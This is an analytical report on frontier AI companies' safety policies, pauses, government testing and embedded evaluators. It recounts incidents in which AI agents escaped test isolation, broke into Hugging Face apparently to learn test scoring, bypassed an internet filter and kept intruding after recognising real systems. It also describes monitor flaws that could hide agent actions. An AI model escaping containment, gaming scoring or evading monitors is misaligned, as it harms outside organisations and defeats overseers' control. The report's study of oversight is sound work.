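Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, tried to measure how strong companies' commitments were as well as whether they existed. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each company was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion, for 780 scores in all. A commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more reviewed the results.

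Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, xAI and Nvidia 16% each, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. A company that adopted the best existing provision from any of the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and the combined score 75%. Seven companies had no provision for internal audit of AI risks, and none promised to let external evaluators publish their findings without interference.

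The low scores partly reflect the standard used. Nuclear engineers had decades to develop their methods, and for some AI risks nobody yet knows what a good safeguard looks like. The median score for safeguards against losing control of an AI system was 6%. That excuse is weaker for internal audit, which banks have done for a long time.

Like the scores for the 2023 White House pledges, the ratings are based on documents, which may not match a company's conduct. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The researchers also did not judge whether a promised process would work, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold even if it was set far too high. They disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's policy, which came third.

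### Promises that depend on rivals

Several companies' policies let them relax their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then press the American government to regulate. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall level of risk does not rise. Since version 3.0, Google DeepMind's framework has let the company weigh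 how much risk its model adds to the risk competitors' models already pose. Meta's threshold applies only to a model that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

The Frontier Model Forum defends this flexibility by arguing that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. The argument has some merit, because withholding a dangerous capability from one more product protects few people if the capability is already freely available elsewhere. But each company judges its rivals for itself, with limited knowledge of what they do in private and a commercial interest in finding them lax.

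The level of safeguards a company starts from also matters. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and could lower them if its rivals were lax. Since February 2026 it has started from a lower level, and it will adopt the stronger safeguards only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. If two developers are each considering an expensive new safeguard, under the old arrangement both adopt it, and neither has an excuse to drop it while the other complies. If each instead waits for strong evidence that the other has adopted it, both may wait indefinitely, even though each would accept the expense if it were sure the other would too. An outside evaluator with inside access to both companies might supply that evidence.

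Anthropic's remaining promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which the company defines by their effect on AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also qualifies if overall AI progress has doubled in speed, or is about to, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. In the policy's example, if computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the speed means two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81.

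If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could pose a catastrophic risk, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It may resume earlier if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are containing the risk, it promises to delay until it contains the risk as well as they do. Neither promise applies in a close race with competitors that are not containing the risk.

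### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic gives three main reasons for version 3.0. First, thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, for example in biology, so crossing one did not produce the clear public warning that it had hoped would persuade governments and other companies to act. Second, governments moved slowly, and American politics shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

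The central argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause.

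Critics reply that the pledge was valuable because it was supposed to hold when keeping it became difficult. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and some now think that no laboratory's safety commitments are worth anything. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, answers in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He concedes that people could easily get a different impression. A commenter on the essay reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

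Both accounts can be true, since the text had an escape clause and people still relied on the promise, partly because staff told them to. A norm depends on that kind of reliance. If the company that introduced these policies treats its central promise as something it can revise, its rivals have less reason to expect restraint from one another.

### Revision or erosion?

Anthropic does better than most developers at giving reasons for its policy changes. It published a long explanation, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. But the explanation was incomplete. Version 3.0 removed radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, which the old policy had only kept under assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for these removals in the new policy. Within six months, Anthropic disclosed evidence that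 its own models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The evidence for Anthropic's reasons is mixed. RAND's judgement supports the claim that one company can't meet the highest security standard alone. The claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe is a prediction, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in believing this prediction.

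Anthropic also removed a duty from its policy shortly before the duty was likely to apply. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of this threshold, but added that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule this out confidently. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one. Anthropic was still examining the danger, and had by then published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

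The effect on risk is harder to judge. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and its Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally, which most developers tell the public little about. Future protection is weaker because a security standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation to the industry. How much the public lost depends on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely, and they conclude that it is better for the company to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it would not keep.

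Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. No outside evaluator has to agree, so the company can correct the policy quickly. It revised the policy four more times between 2 April and 8 July. Some of the changes strengthened oversight, such as one in April that gave the Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report. But two of the four revisions reworked the definition of automated research, on which the remaining promises to delay depend. The company described this threshold as difficult to put into practice, and it probably is, but a threshold does not firmly bind a company that can redefine it as its models approach it.

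By these criteria, Anthropic revised its policy fairly openly, but it still dropped its central promise because nothing obliged its rivals to make a similar one. Its openness makes the loss easier to see and shows other companies how to explain their own changes. But they can also use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their pledges without adding anything like the Risk Reports.

### OpenAI stops its own work

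Five months later, OpenAI did some of what Anthropic had said a company could not be expected to do alone. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, and checked each workload before letting it resume. It later stopped reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

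The work that resumed faced new rules. Programs now monitor the internal activity of the most capable models during training and testing with tools, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If an alarm indicates that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. A competitor that skips this monitoring can use that computing power for its products.

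OpenAI stopped work again in September after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and queried an outside chatbot, Press Trust of India reported. The company halted the run and announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and use with tools of its most capable models. Days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a release is a far greater sacrifice for a company than including an awkward paragraph in a policy, so these decisions are better evidence of restraint than any rating of policy documents.

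### Policy, incident or pressure?

OpenAI's written policy best explains some of the restrictions on Astra, the model the company was preparing in August. The policy places a model at the Critical level for cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Astra did well enough in preliminary tests that OpenAI could not rule this out. On 7 August, the company treated that doubt as sufficient reason to require monitoring whenever Astra used tools and to keep many Astra workloads paused until they met a higher security standard. The policy requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, so a threshold that OpenAI had written in advance changed what its staff could do.

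The framework does not explain the first halt. OpenAI stopped work immediately after the break-in, weeks before its finding about Astra, which had played no part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. At that level, the framework requires security controls during development but does not require full safeguards until release. The damage happened earlier, during testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped.

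OpenAI cites both the incident and the finding about Astra as reasons for the two-week training pause, and outsiders cannot tell whether either alone would have been enough. The September decisions fit the framework less well. The framework tracks three categories of risk, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The phrase "does not stay within its authorised scope" describes a model's behaviour, which none of the thresholds for these categories measures. OpenAI could have relied on its general duty to minimise the risks of a highly capable model before release, but the reports do not establish that it did.

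Outside pressure is the hardest cause to weigh, because OpenAI does not list it and would have little reason to. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack before OpenAI identified its own models as responsible, so OpenAI could not have handled it quietly. By September the Federal Trade Commission was investigating, and the White House was about to collect signatures for its Accord. The Associated Press linked that month's pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer, an embarrassment any company would want to end. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to stop, since models that can break out of a test can damage its own systems.

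The incidents therefore seem to have prompted most of OpenAI's response, with the policy adding specific restrictions on Astra. This is weaker self-governance than the policies promise, because they are meant to make a company stop before something goes wrong. The episode is evidence against the claim that no developer can risk stopping alone. But OpenAI's August training pause lasted two weeks, and the company began releasing Astra in early September. Anthropic's old pledge could have required a pause of unknown length while rivals caught up.

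### Rewriting the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has rewritten its framework before. Under the first version, it could release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could keep developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Version 2, of April 2025, replaced those scores with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a category. The first version included a programme to find new kinds of risk, but Stelling and colleagues did not find one in the second. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the full board can reverse them.

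On 18 August 2026, OpenAI promised to revise its framework again, bringing monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release. It acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and said it intended to involve outside organisations. The announcement included no draft or deadline. OpenAI did not say whether the new framework would set conditions for halting internal tests, the stage at which the July models escaped, or whether it would keep the clause about rivals.

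OpenAI changed its practice before its policy. The 30-minute rule and the monitoring requirements appeared in a blog post, so the company could relax them without amending its safety framework. The difference between practice and policy matters more now that some states have begun to penalise developers for breaking their own published policies.

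## Pre-deployment testing by government institutes

Under its safety policy, a developer judges its own test results. Since 2023, frontier developers have also let government institutes test some of their models before release, although neither British nor American law required this.

### How government testing became expected

The practice dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Bengio and colleagues note that the Bletchley Declaration stressed the risks at the "frontier" of AI. Several leading developers also agreed at the summit to let governments test their next models before release, and Britain and the United States announced institutes to do the testing. The American institute opened inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. In 2025 it became CAISI, and the British institute became the AI Security Institute (UK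 AISI).

In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. It has since reached agreements with other companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's arrangements with major developers as voluntary and focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. In 2025, CAISI also partnered with Scale AI, which builds tests for models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the partnership's first benchmark has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and that Scale has run it on about 30 frontier models.

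Expert testing from a government gives developers a reason to cooperate even if nobody would punish them for refusing. Anthropic credits the two institutes with having "materially improved the security of our systems". This incentive weakens when the tests might delay a launch or produce an embarrassing result.

### One test, from access to publication

UK AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, show how the arrangement works. Anthropic gave the institute early access to the model, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The institute had to establish whether the model was a real step up in cyber capability. It had tested such skills since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with older models. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives no date for the start of access, so readers cannot tell how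 long the testers had.

Test results also depend on which version of a model the testers receive. Anthropic gives outside cyber evaluators models with reduced safeguards, because a safeguard that blocked an attack would hide whether the model could have carried it out. A model may also improve between the test and the release. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, and that a much stronger version went to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme.

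UK AISI began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". On the harder challenges, the institute gave each model five runs of up to 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task at that level.

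Each challenge tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished three of its ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack the equipment itself.

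The simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to their network, but the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It is now building simulations with defenders, because the old ones will soon be too easy to show differences between the best models.

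Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports a later round, in which Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones three times, as Mythos Preview had in the first round. Epoch AI notes that UK AISI tested the stronger version of Mythos Preview. The scores are consistent with UK AISI testing the early version in the first round and the stronger one in the second, though with only ten attempts, luck could explain much of the difference. If the versions did differ, the first published result understated the capabilities of the model that Glasswing members were using. An agreement could reduce this problem by requiring a company to submit the version it plans to release and to report any later changes.

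UK AISI published the first results only after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. It included advice for other organisations, such as installing security updates and controlling who can access their systems. It did not require Anthropic to act, and it has no legal power to delay a release or order a fix. Any duty to act on the results has to come from Anthropic's own policy, under which its executives decide whether the risk is acceptable. Anthropic itself chose to restrict the model to selected organisations at first.

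### The American order of June 2026

Mythos Preview had a larger effect on the White House. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes as a response to advances in AI, particularly that model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified process for testing cyber capability and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the military, decides which models cross that threshold.

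The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, and give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. It has no provision on what a developer should do if the tests go badly.

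Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one earlier draft of the order would have made the scheme mandatory and another allowed 90 days for testing. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could fit the tests around their other preparations without delaying a release.

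In the game with two developers, a company gained 1 by skipping a test, before any penalty. If testing alongside other work cut that gain to 0.2, a penalty of 2 would deter skipping with a one in ten chance of detection instead of one in two. But the government would have a third as much time to find problems.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials then discussed it with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reported that the White House announced no agreements. The framework was still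 secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders could not check whether companies were following it.

The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, criticises the order but accepts that classification stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps tests useful, since models can learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. But the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress. The NSA can replace a poor test much faster than Congress could amend a statute, which lowers the risk of freezing safety norms. Outsiders, however, cannot tell whether it has replaced a poor test or relaxed a good one under pressure.

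The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models by it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluations. These centres already handle classified work and do not depend on AI developers for money. Agencies would still make the final decision, and the threshold could stay secret.

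CAISI, the American body with the longest record of testing these models, has meanwhile weakened. The administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in 2026. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that it has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others hope that the connection will bring the centre more money and influence. An institute that publishes nothing puts little extra pressure on developers, because customers and rivals can't learn which models did badly.

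Developers may also feel less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Tom's Hardware notes that shortly before Mythos Preview appeared, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued. An analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that a government role in choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Such pressure might keep companies in the scheme, but it would depend more on their relations with the government than on the safety of their models.

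### Releases without the expected tests

The 2025 dispute between Google and British lawmakers over Gemini 2.5 Pro arose largely from how little the Seoul commitments specify. Signatories had promised to assess risks before deployment and to explain how governments were involved, if at all, but not to give an institute access by a certain date or to publish a report on the day of release. Google could therefore answer that it was keeping its promises, even though it published the model card weeks after the release. A deadline for the report would have settled much of the dispute without dictating which tests developers must run.

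*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a more direct departure in September 2026, citing reports that UK AISI would not get access to the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign agreements with the American institute, so their refusal would damage the norm more than a newcomer's would.

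The June order may make such refusals more common. If a foreign institute counts as a trusted partner, it can test a model only after the American government has, and a company in a hurry may not want to wait for a second round of tests. It is unclear whether this played any part in September. Either way, UK AISI could not insist on access.

### When the tests became dangerous

Two months earlier, Anthropic had stopped outside cyber tests for a much better reason. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber evaluations. It found signs that Claude might have reached the internet and stopped all such evaluations that same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 runs the company reviewed, Claude had gained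 unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

The runs were capture-the-flag exercises in an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of one organisation's data and continued after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. A newer research model stopped once it realised that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations before publishing its account, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

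Anthropic attributes the incidents mainly to a badly configured test, though it also faulted the models' behaviour. Its other safety checks had missed the problem, and it later acknowledged that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution, to test whether a model stays within its limits.

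Government testers can have similar accidents. On 4 August, UK AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

Anthropic kept external cyber evaluations of unreleased models on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and announced on 31 August that they had resumed. It also paused some of its riskier training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the practices that it has asked every organisation to adopt before testing an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards:

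- Keep the model in a sealed environment, with no internet access by default, and check the seal before each evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape first, under close human supervision, so that staff can find weaknesses.
- Confirm that each challenge has a solution, because models often look for other routes when a target is unreachable.
- State in every prompt which systems and actions are allowed.
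- Monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes outside those limits.

These precautions address the failures of July quite closely. But Anthropic wrote them for the people who test its models, and an evaluator who objects may lose access. Some precautions make a test less realistic, since real attackers have the internet. Anthropic says that when a test needs a connection, it will work with evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that strays. It would be better for developers and government institutes to agree on such conditions, so that a company could not use them to avoid an unwelcome test.

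### A legal duty that allows a halt

Suppose that a law in force that July had required Anthropic to run the same external cyber tests every month, with a fine for each one it missed. On 23 July, the company would have had to either pay the fine or run tests that might lead to attacks on strangers. A cautious company would pay, but one anxious about its compliance record might keep testing and hope that the next environment was sealed. The requirement would have become a frozen one at that point, because it would have stayed in force when everyone had good reason to think that stopping was safer.

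A law that required the tests only before a release would have done less harm. Anthropic could have stopped testing at once and held back any untested model until the tests resumed, so the halt would have delayed its releases without endangering anybody else. The delay would have given it a reason to repair the tests quickly, but also a reason to search less thoroughly for problems. Anthropic discovered the intrusions by searching its own records, and a company with a launch planned for the following week might put off such a search.

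Legislators could deal with much of this by writing a suspension clause into the duty. Either the developer or the evaluator could stop a test immediately if it had evidence that the test endangered others. The developer would then have, say, three days to send that evidence to the regulator. The suspension would end after 30 days unless the regulator extended it on the advice of an independent evaluator. Until testing resumed, the developer could release the model only if other tests provided comparable evidence of its capabilities.

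Anthropic's conduct in July came fairly close to this standard. It identified all three incidents the day after it stopped testing, notified Irregular and began contacting the affected organisations on the fourth day, and told the public on the seventh. It would have needed to move slightly faster to meet a three-day deadline. If its new safeguards were not ready when the 30 days ran out on 22 August, it would have had to persuade somebody outside the company that it needed longer.

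The restriction on release is the most important part of the clause. It would prevent a developer from calling a troublesome test unsafe, suspending it and launching the model anyway, so a false alarm would only delay the developer's own product. The restriction could be unfair to a careful company, since a fault in an evaluator's computers might hold up a harmless model. The clause would therefore need to accept evidence from other tests, and somebody would have to judge within days whether that evidence was good enough. The American centre, with its small budget and no permanent leader, would struggle to do that for several developers at once.

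## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Government institutes usually test a model shortly before its release, but the worst incidents of summer 2026 happened earlier, while developers were still training or testing their models. To catch such problems, outsiders have to see what a company does with a model long before launch. Embedded evaluators work inside a developer and use its internal systems, but another organisation employs them. Anthropic gave a team of embedded evaluators this kind of access in October 2026, and OpenAI announced its own programme in November.

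### The Hugging Face breach and its investigators

From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The roughly 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 700 of them joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, and it let outsiders investigate.

Two researchers came from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that works on AI safety. They spent two days on site, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Their report of 26 August concluded that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked. Because there was so much material, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement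 they rated well below that of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident" or hard to understand. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, discounts the investigation for this reason. The problems with the agents' work are at least as good a reason to give the next investigators more than six days.

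METR and Redwood were also running a longer exercise at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each organisation examined the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The exercise was not designed as an inquiry into the breach. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, though OpenAI had them accompanied on site. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has since fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

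In this exercise, two people found serious flaws in three weeks. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the removals on their own, so readers could not judge what it left out.

### Two pledges on one day

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that every frontier developer give a team of embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the training that produced them. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day that his company would do the same.

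Rivalry strengthened a norm here, at least as a stated commitment. The White House Accord later that month also called for an external auditor or evaluator, but a company could satisfy it with an auditor who never worked on site.

The pledges also went far beyond what OpenAI had offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside testers. The contracts required testers to get written approval before publishing anything, and made their own terms confidential. If OpenAI had refused a tester's requests, the tester could not freely tell readers about it.

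Agreeing on new terms proved difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A later Reuters report, carried by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, says Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The companies' worry has some basis, since a new training method may be both the most valuable thing a developer owns and the best evidence of how dangerous its next model will be.

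### Six METR researchers at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture.

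In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore see the unpublished material and give the public their evidence and conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise, including an understanding of how tests can mislead, and independence, so they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists two further conditions from the announcement: sufficient access and freedom to publish.

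Few evaluators get all of this, because Anthropic is building three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. The top tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

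Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. It can require METR to redact information in narrow, predefined categories, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the contents. If Anthropic redacted an embarrassing paragraph by claiming that it described a model's architecture, METR could tell readers that it rejected the claim, and Anthropic would then have to defend itself in public.

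### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, around the time California sued the company over the summer's incidents. OpenAI has separate agreements with four organisations and has given each its own task.

Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to study what it calls subversion: a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, aligned or under control. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

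Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task as intended. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, at least one of them purely internal, and to their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

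METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. METR will set its own priorities within that run, though OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on another review of the monitoring system. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

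The three arrangements with the most detailed public terms differ as follows.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Whether models attempt subversion, and whether anyone would notice | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
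| Access | Tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI decides on each further request |
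| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as with a colleague | OpenAI approves the contacts | OpenAI approves the contacts |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Right to discuss redactions | METR may dispute them publicly | Apollo may explain their effect on its conclusions | Transluce may say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

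OpenAI also controls how its assessors use what employees tell them. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitor during a training run, Apollo may publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it (known as attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the run's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule gives some protection against publishing office gossip as fact, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if the only evidence is what somebody said.

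When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce has no further appeal if the committee sides with the executives. The committee will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings, so it would learn of a serious problem even if the public did not.

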